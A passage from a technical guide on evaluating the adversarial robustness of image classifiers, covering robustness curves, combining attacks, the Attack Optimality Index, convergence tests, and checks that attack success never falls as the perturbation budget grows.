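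To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the distances and counts how many are larger than each budget. Adding another point to the curve requires no further attacks. Images on which the attack failed have an infinite distance, so they count as correct at every budget.

The two routes produce attacks of similar quality. In *AttackBench*, the fixed-budget attack APGD, run with a search over budgets, beat every minimum-distance attack under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ0, the minimum-distance attack σ-zero was easily the best.

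### The best result for each image

No attack is best on every image, so evaluators usually run several. They should keep the smallest distance found for each image, instead of choosing the attack that does best on average. Suppose two attacks find these distances for four images:

| True minimum distance | Attack A | Attack B | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
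| 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

At budget 8, attack A leaves two of the four images correctly classified and attack B leaves three. Reporting only the better attack, A, gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But an attacker can try both on each image, and together they break three of the four, so the robust accuracy is at most 25%.

Carlini and colleagues note that the best single attack often comes very close to the combined result, and Croce and Hein's tests mostly support this. For the first model in their results, the best single attack left 59.54% accuracy and all four together left 59.53%. The gap was larger for some unusual defenses. For one CIFAR-10 model, FAB caused no new misclassifications and left accuracy at 79.3%. APGD with cross-entropy left 40.0%, and Square Attack left 20.4%. Combining the results image by image lowered accuracy to 18.5%.

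The same rule applies to restarts, target classes and the steps within a run. *AttackBench* found that many programs return the last image an attack produced, even if an earlier one was closer to the original. It therefore monitors every query and saves the best adversarial example itself.

For randomized models, taking the best of many attempts would also count errors that happened by chance. Croce and Hein instead choose, for each image, the attack that works best on average over five runs.

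### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

The attack frontier is the curve built from the smallest distance that any attack in a pool achieves for each image. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, so it is a practical standard for judging single attacks when the ideal curve is unknown.

The Attack Optimality Index compares the area under an attack's curve with the area under the frontier. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and let A₀ be the clean accuracy. The index is

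AOI = (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the frontier),

with both areas measured from budget 0 to ε₀. The product A₀ · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose the frontier for the ten example images equals the true distances. Then ε₀ is 31 and A₀ · ε₀ is 0.9 × 31 = 27.9. The area under the frontier is the average of the ten distances, 10.2. Consider again the attack whose distances are 1.5 times too large. With distances above 31 cut off at 31, the average is 13.75, so

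AOI = (27.9 − 13.75) / (27.9 − 10.2) = 0.80.

An index of 80% is low, since good attacks score in the high nineties. This attack overstates robust accuracy by 20 points at budget 16. In this example, an index of 99% would mean an average overstatement of about 0.6 points over the whole range.

The index also depends on the hardest image. If the last of the ten distances were 62 instead of 31, the same attack would score 92%, though it would still find distances 1.5 times too large. The score rises because the longer range adds budgets at which the attack's curve nearly matches the frontier. Scores are therefore easier to compare between attacks on one model than between models.

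A more serious limitation is that the frontier can be no better than the attacks in its pool. If a defense defeats every attack in the pool, the frontier will be far too high, and an attack can score 100% while missing most adversarial examples.

### AttackBench

*AttackBench* introduced this index, under the name "local optimality", to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 queries per image. For fixed-budget attacks, this limit covers the entire binary search.

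No attack reached 100% on average. On CIFAR-10 the highest scores were 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞, so combining attacks has the most room to improve results under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Nearly all the leading attacks set the step size independently of the gradient's size, and none of the top-scoring attacks keeps it fixed. This fits the reasons for PGD's failures, since very small gradients can stall an attack and a fixed step may be too coarse to find the closest misclassified input.

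As on CIFAR-10, APGD's score on ImageNet depended heavily on the software. Under ℓ∞, one library's version scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. *AttackBench* notes that the library's version used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. Restarts can do harm when queries are limited, because an attack that runs five times at each perturbation budget may run out of queries before it reaches the smaller budgets.

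The rankings describe what attacks achieve within 2,000 queries. This limit favors quick methods over slow ones such as Carlini and Wagner's, whose usual implementations repeat a 10,000-step run several times. The order may differ for an evaluator with more computing power.

### Choosing a set of attacks

Running every attack in a large pool on every new model would take a lot of compute. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues described a way to choose a smaller set. Their pool has seven minimum-distance methods, including APGDmin, and most can also run with five random restarts or target nine wrong classes. They ran the pool on 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

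They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks. Starting with an empty set, a program repeatedly adds an attack, or gives more queries to one already in the set, choosing whatever raises the average AOI most per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each set extends the one before, so an evaluator can begin with the smallest and continue later without wasting work. For ℓ∞, the 4,000-query set consists of one run of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack and several runs of APGDmin with two losses.

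Scionis and colleagues then compared the sets with AutoAttack on the other 13 models. At 12,000 queries the results were:

| Distance | Models where the set's AOI was at least as high | Models where its accuracy at the standard budget was at least as low | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
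| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Under ℓ2, the new set has a clear advantage, which reached 4.8 points on one ImageNet model. Under ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack remains slightly ahead, and the new set was strictly better on only one of the 13 models and tied on four. The differences are small, however. The largest gap in AutoAttack's favour was 0.9 points, or nine of the 1,000 images.

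AutoAttack has an advantage in the accuracy comparison because it spends all its queries on the budget being tested, while the new sets are meant to do well over the whole curve. The AOI comparison favors the new sets because its frontier comes from the pool that supplied them and does not include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten budgets with straight lines. Where the real curve gradually flattens out, these lines run above it and make AutoAttack look weaker. Under ℓ∞, where most of the AOI differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point, this error could account for part of the new sets' lead.

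The saving in computation is easier to establish. At one ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack used between 192 queries per image on a model with no robustness and 6,691 on one of the most robust, because it tries the next attack on each image where the previous one failed. A ten-point curve needs ten AutoAttack runs, while a set of minimum-distance attacks gives the whole curve with at most 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues also use the curves to rank the models without choosing a single budget.

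All the attacks in their pool follow gradients, and they warn that the results will not be faithful for defenses that hide gradients or contain steps without usable derivatives. At least one of AutoAttack's components, Square Attack, avoids this problem. For a new ℓ∞ defense, a sensible plan is to compute the curve with minimum-distance attacks, run AutoAttack at a few budgets, and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. If AutoAttack finds an adversarial example at 8/255, the image's minimum distance is at most 8/255, so the evaluator can lower any larger recorded distance to the size of that perturbation.

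### Testing convergence

An attack that stops too early overstates robustness, and the number of steps needed differs between models. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but that researchers have needed a million in some cases.

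To check whether an attack runs for enough steps, the evaluator attacks a sample of the images with 100 steps and then with 200, and counts the images that only the longer attack breaks. If there are 12 such images in 1,000, and the shorter attack broke none that the longer one missed, robust accuracy has fallen by 1.2 percentage points and 100 steps were too few. The evaluator then tries 400 steps, and keeps doubling until robust accuracy almost stops changing.

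An attack may converge at 2/255 and still be improving at 32/255, which would make the right-hand side of the curve too high. The test should therefore cover at least the smallest and largest budgets and the steepest part of the curve between them. With a minimum-distance attack, the evaluator can compare each image's distance before and after doubling, which also reveals improvements too small to change the accuracy at any chosen budget.

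Restarts need a test of their own. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST model at a budget of 0.3 with different numbers of steps and random starts:

| Steps per run | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Accuracy was still falling after 2,000 steps per image. Croce and Hein later measured 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on their copy of the model, which had slightly different clean accuracy. Square Attack alone accounted for nearly all of that result, so a different kind of search found errors that PGD had missed.

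APGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of steps. Croce and Hein show that a longer run raises the loss more slowly at first but reaches a higher value in the end. The state after 100 steps of a 200-step run is therefore not the result of a 100-step attack, and the evaluator has to run the two lengths separately.

Doubling the number of steps can reveal that an attack stopped too soon, but not that it is stuck. PGD with a fixed step size may already be cycling, and an attack whose gradient is zero will not move however long it runs. On the CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.7% accuracy under cross-entropy, more steps of the same attack would have changed little, while a different loss cut the accuracy almost in half. Once more steps no longer change the result, the evaluator should change the step size, the starting points and the loss, and add any newly broken images to the curve.

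## Checking that success never falls as the budget grows

A larger budget cannot make a model harder to attack. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, either the attack missed some of the model's errors or the evaluator compared results that aren't comparable. The check needs only the results at two budgets and no knowledge of how the model works.

### The proof

If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every valid image within distance ε₁ of an original image x is also within ε₂ of it. Any misclassified image within the smaller budget is therefore also within the larger one. If an attacker can successfully attack x at one budget, the same altered image works at every larger budget, so the true success rate cannot fall as the budget grows.

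The proof works for any of the four distances, and for targeted attacks if the target stays the same. It assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that the evaluator uses the same test images, pixel range and rule for success at both budgets. It also treats the budget as an upper limit. If the evaluator instead adds noise of size exactly ε, each budget tests a different set of perturbed images, and accuracy can rise or fall as ε grows.

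### Flat stretches

The true success rate can stay the same as the budget grows. None of the ten example images has a minimum distance above 6 and below 9, so the rate is the same at budgets 6, 7 and 8. Carlini and colleagues are therefore too strict when their checklist tells evaluators to verify that a larger budget "strictly increases" attack success. Their explanation of that item is more careful and treats only a fall in success as a sign of a flawed attack. Athalye and colleagues write that success should rise "monotonically", and add that a much larger budget should bring much more success. It is sensible to expect such a large increase, but the proof does not guarantee it.

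With thousands of images, the minimum distances are usually well spread out, so a long flat stretch below 100% is worth investigating. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, raised the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. The average white-box success rate stayed between 99.5% and 100% on vision transformers, where it had almost no room to rise, and between 93.1% and 94.1% on convolutional networks. For the convolutional curve to be right, about 6% of the images would need minimum distances above 32/255, with hardly any between 2/255 and 32/255. It is more likely that the attacks failed on that 6% for a reason that a larger budget does not fix, such as masked gradients. The paper instead concludes that success and budget capture different aspects of an attack.

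### Dips from one-step attacks

The proof covers all the images an attacker may use, but a real attack tries only a few of them. A one-step attack tries one image at each budget. At budget 8 it moves nearly every pixel value by 8, and at budget 16 it moves them by 16 without retrying the earlier image. If the model misclassifies the first image but not the second, the attack succeeds at budget 8 and fails at budget 16.

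In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their attacks pushed each image towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, in a single step or in up to 20 small ones. The budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy at ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
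| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| On one-step examples | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| On one-step examples | Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The ordinary model's accuracy rises by 2.3 points between budgets 8 and 16, so at least 1,150 images that the attack caused the model to misclassify at 8 were classified correctly at 16. The dip in attack success understates the problem on the second model. Its one-step curve varies by only a point, but the many-step attack shows that a model trained in the same way has almost no robustness at budget 16.

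One-step attacks fail at larger budgets because they rely on a gradient computed at the original image. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, measured how quickly that gradient becomes inaccurate. Many networks contain units that pass on only positive values (ReLU) and units that pass on only the largest of several values (max pooling). In a small CIFAR-10 network, a one-step attack at 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which value was passed on in 20.60% of the pooling units. More units switched as the budget grew, so the original gradient described the network less accurately.

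Training on one-step examples can make the gradient misleading. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) suggests that following the original image's gradient then lowers the loss at some budgets instead of raising it. Kurakin and colleagues found that a model trained and tested with one-step attacks that use the correct label was more accurate under attack than without it. They call this label leaking, because the model apparently learns to read the correct label from the pattern that the attack adds. The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or didn't use the correct label. Attacks also raised the accuracy of Sabre, a defense discussed in the section on high distortion.

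The curve for a one-step attack can also stay flat over a wide range of budgets without dipping. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), accuracy on the same 50,000 images stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32, then fell slowly to almost 0 at 128.

### Dips from iterative attacks

The success rate of a multi-step attack can dip as the budget grows because the attack's path changes with the budget. Suppose a model makes a mistake only when one pixel is between 5 and 7 brightness levels above its original value. With a step of ε/4, an attack at budget 8 tries 2, 4 and then 6, where it succeeds. At budget 16 it tries 4, 8, 12 and 16, and misses the error. A fixed step of 2 would find the error at both budgets, but the attack may then have too few steps to explore the larger region, especially if it starts from a random point far from the nearest error. Lee and Chandrakasan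 trained one network that had 7.11% accuracy after five steps of PGD but less than 0.1% after 100. The convergence tests described earlier can detect when an attack has too few steps.

Maximizing the loss can also make an attack miss a success. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 on one altered image and another class 0.45, so it misclassifies the image. On a second image, it gives the correct class 0.35 and the two others 0.33 and 0.32, so it classifies the image correctly. The cross-entropy loss is still higher on the second image, because it depends only on the correct class's probability. If only the larger budget allows the second image, an attack that keeps the image with the highest loss will succeed at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one. Saving every misclassified image the attack finds prevents this.

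The largest dips come from masked gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They then used APGD to attack 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, all classified correctly beforehand, with either cross-entropy loss or a simplified DLR loss, the difference between the two classes' logits.

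| Network | Loss | Accuracy at 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, VGG-16's accuracy appears to rise from 0% at a smaller budget to 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the whole image. ResNet-20 seems almost four times as accurate at 16/255 as at 4/255. Changing the loss removes both of these drops in attack success.

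Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to the rounding problem described earlier, in which the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly 0 when the network is very confident. For one filled bubble, ResNet-20 produced logits of about 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "empty", so the probability of "filled" rounded to 1. The difference between the logits is still about 98, and its gradient still gives the attack a useful direction.

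This explains why the attack stalls, but not why it stalls more often at larger budgets. One possible reason is that APGD's first step is twice the budget, so a larger budget can move the image further into a region where the network classifies it correctly and the gradient is zero.

Gradient masking can occur in networks without a defense. Lee and Chandrakasan reported it in several conventionally trained networks five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to see it. In both cases, losses close to zero caused the masking. An evaluator should therefore run this check on the undefended baseline as well as on the defense.

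### Checking each image

The total number of successes can rise with the budget even when the attack fails on some images it broke at a smaller budget. Suppose an attack on the ten example images gives the following results. The table leaves out the image that the model misclassifies before the attack.

| True minimum distance | Broken at budget 8 | Broken at budget 16 | Broken at either budget | Breakable at budget 16 |
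|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 14 | no | no | no | yes |
| 20 | no | no | no | no |
| 31 | no | no | no | no |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The number of successes rises from 4 to 5, so the curve passes the check. But the attack broke the first image at budget 8 and failed on it at budget 16. If the model is deterministic, the attack must have missed an adversarial example at budget 16, because the one it found at budget 8 is still allowed. The evaluator can conclude this without knowing any of the true distances.

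Evaluators should therefore compare the results image by image and count these reversals. When a paper publishes only totals, a reader can still work out the minimum number. The VGG-16 curve contains at least 453 reversals between 64/255 and 255/255, and the ResNet-20 curve contains at least 479 between 4/255 and 16/255. The true counts may be higher, because images on which the attack succeeds only at the larger budget offset some of the reversals in the totals.

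A reversal can also help the evaluator debug the attack. The evaluator can first reload the altered image saved at the smaller budget and classify it again, to rule out a mistake in saving or rounding. If the model still misclassifies it, the evaluator can compare the model's loss on that image with its loss on the image the attack produced at the larger budget. A higher loss on the saved image means the search failed to find the best point. A lower loss means the attack was maximizing a loss that does not reliably indicate misclassification, as in the cross-entropy example above.

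### Carrying successes forward

A success at a smaller budget is also valid at a larger one, so the evaluator can count it there. In the table, this raises the successes at budget 16 from 5 to 6. Robust accuracy, which also treats the image that the model got wrong from the start as a failure, falls from 40% to 30%, closer to the true 20%. The image with a minimum distance of 14 is still counted as robust because the attack did not break it at either budget.

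For a final estimate of a model's robustness, successes should be carried forward, because leaving them out would report images as robust when the evaluator already has adversarial examples for them. Three cases call for more care:

- To check an attack, the evaluator needs the results before anything is carried forward, since the adjusted curve cannot dip.
- To compare attacks at one budget, each should be judged on its own run at that budget, or all should get the same chance to reuse earlier results.
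- On a randomized model, a success at the smaller budget may have been luck, so the evaluator should carry the altered image forward and test it again.

The paper should also include the raw curve, for instance as a thin line beside the adjusted one, with the number of reversals at each budget. A wide gap between the two lines means that the attack needs repair. Carrying successes forward would bring the VGG-16 curve down to the correct 0% at 255/255. The adjusted ResNet-20 curve would look normal but still be wrong, because carrying successes forward only guarantees that it stays at or below 16.8%, while the other loss shows that the true accuracy is 0% at every budget in the table.

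Curves from minimum-distance attacks, like those of Scionis and colleagues, cannot dip even when the attack is poor, so they need a different test. An evaluator can run a fixed-budget attack at a few budgets and compare the results for each image. Suppose the budget is 8. If the fixed-budget attack fails on an image with a recorded distance of 5, it missed an adversarial example within its budget. If it succeeds on an image with a recorded distance of 12, the minimum-distance attack missed a closer example.

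### Sampling noise and randomness

If the evaluator uses the same images at every budget and the model is deterministic, sampling noise cannot explain a drop in success at a larger budget. Even one image on which the attack succeeds at a smaller budget but fails at a larger one proves that the attack missed an adversarial example, because the smaller perturbation is still allowed. Random starting points may have caused the failure, and more restarts may fix it.

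Sampling noise can make accuracy appear to rise with the budget when the evaluator draws new images at each budget. Suppose accuracy is 40% on 500 images at budget 8 and 43% on another 500 at budget 16. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 6 points either way, so the second sample may just have contained images that were harder to attack. Running both budgets on the same images would show whether this was the cause.

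A randomized model can produce apparent reversals even when the attack works well. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 images, the perturbation found at budget 8 fools the model 60% of the time and the one found at budget 16 fools it 80% of the time. If the evaluator tests each perturbation once, the chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so about 120 images would look like reversals even though the attack improved at the larger budget.

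The proof still applies to the probability of an error, since changes allowed at the smaller budget remain allowed at the larger one, so the highest probability that any allowed change can achieve cannot fall. To check for a real reversal, the evaluator should test both saved images many times with fresh randomness and compare how often each fools the model. The earlier runs are not enough because the attack may have saved the first image after a lucky success.

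Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the model's randomness to a single value and checking that the attack then succeeds. This makes the model deterministic, so the check on single images applies exactly. If reversals appear only after you restore the randomness, the attack may be following gradients that are too noisy. Athalye and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

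Randomness can also come from outside the model. Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their altered ballots, and found that the accuracy of two of their networks did not fall steadily as the budget grew. They note that the attack did not account for the noise from printing and scanning. The budget limited the change to the digital file, but the network received the scanned version, so a larger change to the file was not necessarily more effective after printing and scanning.

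### Published curves that pass

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, report robust accuracy that falls with each increase in budget. Their defense adds a second network that tries to correct the first one's answers. Under a 40-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 44.83% at 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255 and 8.12% at 64/255. The attack's step size was 0.007, so it could move a pixel by up to 0.28 in total, slightly more than the 0.25 needed to reach the edge of the largest budget from the original image.

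Zhou and colleagues argue that their method does not rely on gradient masking, citing the curve among several results. The curve is reassuring, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.43%, so the PGD curve overstated accuracy there by at least 5.4 percentage points. They also published only totals, which cannot rule out reversals on individual images.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports another smooth curve for a defended vision transformer, with accuracy falling from 76.13% at 2/255 to 68.25% at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. The attacker in this test did not know about the defense, so the paper rightly describes the results as an upper bound on robustness. It also reports separate attacks aimed at the defense.

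### Two related checks

Two other items on the 2019 checklist depend on the same argument, that a stronger attacker has all of a weaker one's options. An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step, because the attacker can start from the single-step attack's image and keep searching. A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box attack, because an attacker who knows everything about the model can ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack.

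As with budgets, this ordering applies to what the attackers could achieve, and particular programs may not follow it. For example, a program that takes small steps may never try the image that a one-step attack tries. If the weaker attack breaks an image that the stronger one does not, the stronger attack has failed on that image, and the evaluator should still count the weaker attack's success. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking at what such images have in common, and plotting the loss at each step to see where the search goes wrong.

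Zhou and colleagues' defense passes both checks. One step of PGD left 76.81% accuracy, compared with 44.83% after 40 steps. In the black-box test, which used adversarial images made on a different model, PGD left 70.13% and AutoAttack left 67.30%, compared with 44.83% and 39.43% in the white-box test. However, the one-step comparison may have been easy to pass. If the single step was also 0.007, it moved each pixel value less than a quarter of the way to the edge of the budget. A single step as large as the whole budget would have been a harder test.

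In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) claim that their defense passes all three checks and that larger budgets steadily strengthen the attacks. The second claim is true of their defended models under white-box attack, but the undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under a one-step attack rises from 4.3% at a budget of 0.04 to 11.7% at 0.12.

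The defended models fail the other two checks in places. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 82.5% under an iterative attack but 62.8% under the one-step attack. The iterative attack is described as taking ten steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.1. If it started from the original image, it would give identical results at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The published accuracies are 82.5%, 73.3% and 60.5%, so the settings must have differed from the description.

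On the defended CIFAR-10 model, an iterative attack with momentum did better without access to the model than with it:

| Budget | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 34.3% | 42.0% |
| 0.12 | 32.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.20 | 32.4% | 11.2% |

The accuracy in the white-box column falls with each increase in budget, so this attack would have passed a check on the budget alone. Comparing it with the black-box version shows that it missed more than 20% of the images at a budget of 0.20. White-box PGD did better, reducing accuracy to 14.6% at 0.12 and 7.5% at 0.20, so the failure is in this one attack, not in all the white-box tests.

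## Extending the curve to full attack success

The white-box momentum attack in the last example left about 32% accuracy at every budget from 0.12 to 0.20. When a curve levels off like this, either no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel the remaining images or the attack has stopped working. Raising the budget until it no longer restricts the attacker helps show which, because a working attack should then succeed on every image against almost any classifier.

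### Why an unbounded attack should always succeed

With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart under ℓ∞, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can replace the image with any other. If the model assigns at least one valid image to a class other than the original's correct one, the attacker can submit that image. Carlini and colleagues describe this as switching the input to an actual instance of another class.

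At the full budget, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any deterministic model that can give two different answers. Suppose the model labels one image "cat" and another "ship". The attacker submits the ship image in place of every cat and the cat image in place of everything else, and the model gets every answer wrong. This argument doesn't depend on gradients, so it also holds for defenses that mask them.

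The ballot networks from the previous section are an example. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker could replace any filled bubble with an empty one, or vice versa. The correctly classified bubbles in Mahmood and colleagues' test therefore included an adversarial example for every image, but APGD with the cross-entropy loss failed on most images for ResNet-20.

### Exceptions

An unbounded attack should reduce a classifier's accuracy to 0% unless the model gives every input the same answer, so Athalye and colleagues are slightly too broad in writing that this should hold for "any classifier". A model that always answers "cat" gets every cat right at every budget, so with ten equally frequent classes its accuracy stays at 10%. The evaluator can rule this out by checking that the model's answers on clean images include at least two classes. This check isn't enough for a targeted attack, which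 can reach 100% success only if some valid input makes the model predict the target class.

Extra constraints on the attacker can also keep the success rate below 100%. In Biggio, Corona and colleagues' experiment, attackers disguising malicious PDF files could add keywords but not remove any. If adding keywords never lowered a detector's score, a detected file would stay detected however many were added. The success rate would then level off below 100% even under a perfect attack. An evaluator who relies on this exception has to show that no allowed input would work, because one failed attack doesn't prove it.

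A constraint on meaning has a similar effect. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) aims for robustness to altered images that a person would still assign to the original class. If an evaluator counted only misclassifications of such images as successful attacks, a model that always agreed with people would keep its full accuracy at any budget. Most robustness curves count every misclassification within the budget, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

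The third case is a model that may abstain. If a rejected input counts as a failed attack, the attacker needs an input that the model accepts and misclassifies. A model that rejects everything has no such input, but it is useless. A usable model accepts most clean images from several classes, so the attacker can submit one from another class. Abstention therefore rarely justifies a success rate below 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold, which would show whether a model is robust because it rejects too many inputs.

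*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to a detector for speech recognition. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, compares the result with the start of the full transcript, and flags the recording if the two differ too much. In the defense's original evaluation, even an attack with no limit on distortion sometimes failed to fool it. This alone made Tramèr and colleagues confident that the evaluation contained an error, since an attacker can always add enough noise to drown out the original speech. They built an attack that pushed the full transcript towards a chosen phrase and the partial transcript towards the beginning of that phrase. The attack produced the phrase and fooled the detector every time.

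For a randomized model, the evaluator should look for a replacement image that the model reliably assigns to another class, because a single attempt can fail by chance.

### A limit from ordinary images

The same argument gives a limit for every budget:

1. Run the model on a large pool of valid images, such as the training and test sets, and record its answers.
2. For each test image, find the pool images that the model assigns to a class other than the test image's correct one.
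3. Record the distance to the nearest of them.
4. At each budget, plot the share of test images whose recorded distance is larger.

Each recorded distance belongs to a real adversarial example, so the ideal robustness curve lies on or below this limit. If a measured curve rises above it, the attack has missed adversarial examples that the evaluator could have found just by searching the pool of images. Images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation have a distance of 0 because they are already in the pool.

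The calculation takes little compute. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 50,000 training images, it needs about 51,000 forward passes and 50 million distance calculations, with no gradients. The ten-budget PGD test described earlier needed up to two million passes.

Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If a model labels those neighbors correctly, its median minimum adversarial distance must also be less than 9, so its accuracy at a budget of 9 can't exceed 50%. Their figure uses the true labels, but an evaluator should use the model's predictions, because a 7 that the model mistakes for a 1 doesn't help attack an image of a 1.

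True labels do give a second limit, which holds for every deterministic model that must answer. If two test images from different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each. Any label the model gives this image is wrong for at least one of the two, so the model must fail on at least one of them at budget D/2. If 1,000 test digits contain 300 such pairs, with no digit in more than one pair and each pair at most 9 apart in ℓ2 distance, no such model can have more than 70% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5.

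Both limits are usually far above the ideal curve at the budgets researchers care about. Suppose the nearest suitable images lie between 90/255 and 180/255 from the nine example images that the model classifies correctly. The limit would stay at 90% for all budgets below 90/255, although the true accuracy is 50% at 8/255 and 0% from 31/255. It would reveal an error only if the measured curve were still above zero at 180/255. The limit is especially loose for MNIST under ℓ∞, because two digits almost always differ in at least one pixel by nearly the full range from black to white. A plain grey image often gives a tighter ℓ∞ limit, as the next section explains.

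The nearest images are also good starting points for an attack. The evaluator can test the image halfway between the original and its neighbor, then keep halving the interval in which the model's answer changes. Ten such tests locate a change to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. From there, the attack can move along the decision boundary towards the original. The Boundary Attack does this using only the model's final answers, and Carlini and colleagues note that its distances are often comparable to those of the best white-box attacks, though it needs many more queries. Because an attack of this kind starts from an image the model already misclassifies, masked gradients near the original can't stop it from finding an adversarial example, but the one it finds may be farther from the original than necessary.

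### Choosing the axis

Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero. For a minimum-distance attack, accuracy reaches zero at the largest distance the attack found, provided it succeeded on every image. For a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator doesn't know this point in advance, so the safe choice is to make the last run at the largest possible distance. This is 1 under ℓ∞ and the square root of the number of pixel values under ℓ2. The ℓ2 maximum is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10.

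The full range makes the standard budgets hard to see. On an axis from 0 to 1 that is 15 centimetres wide, 8/255 lies less than half a centimetre from the left edge. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5, is under 1% of the full range, and so is the budget of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. There are two simple remedies:

- Draw two panels, one that covers the budgets around the standard one and another that runs to zero accuracy.
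- Use a logarithmic axis. From 1/255 to 255/255, it puts 8/255 about three-eighths of the way along. It has no place for a budget of 0, so the clean accuracy needs its own mark at the left edge.

A vertical line at the standard budget lets readers compare the curve with published results. Scionis and colleagues draw such a line on their full curves. If a few images need such large budgets that they stretch the axis, the evaluator can shorten it and give the budget at which the attack succeeds on every image in the caption.

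AutoAttack runs at a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues chose its budgets separately for each model to place the runs where accuracy is falling. They used nine percentiles of the distances in that model's attack frontier, plus the standard budget. An evaluator who copies this method should add one run at the full range, because the percentiles may leave out the hardest images.

Results at the far end of the axis have little bearing on practical security. For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues regard changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255 some altered images look partly like another class, and at 32/255 the changes are plainly visible and often alter the class a person would choose. They consider robustness at 32/255 irrelevant in practice. They also find that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. A model that keeps 10%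 accuracy at 64/255 under a strong attack isn't necessarily better than one that keeps none, but the evaluator still needs budgets that large to check the attack.

### When the curve levels off

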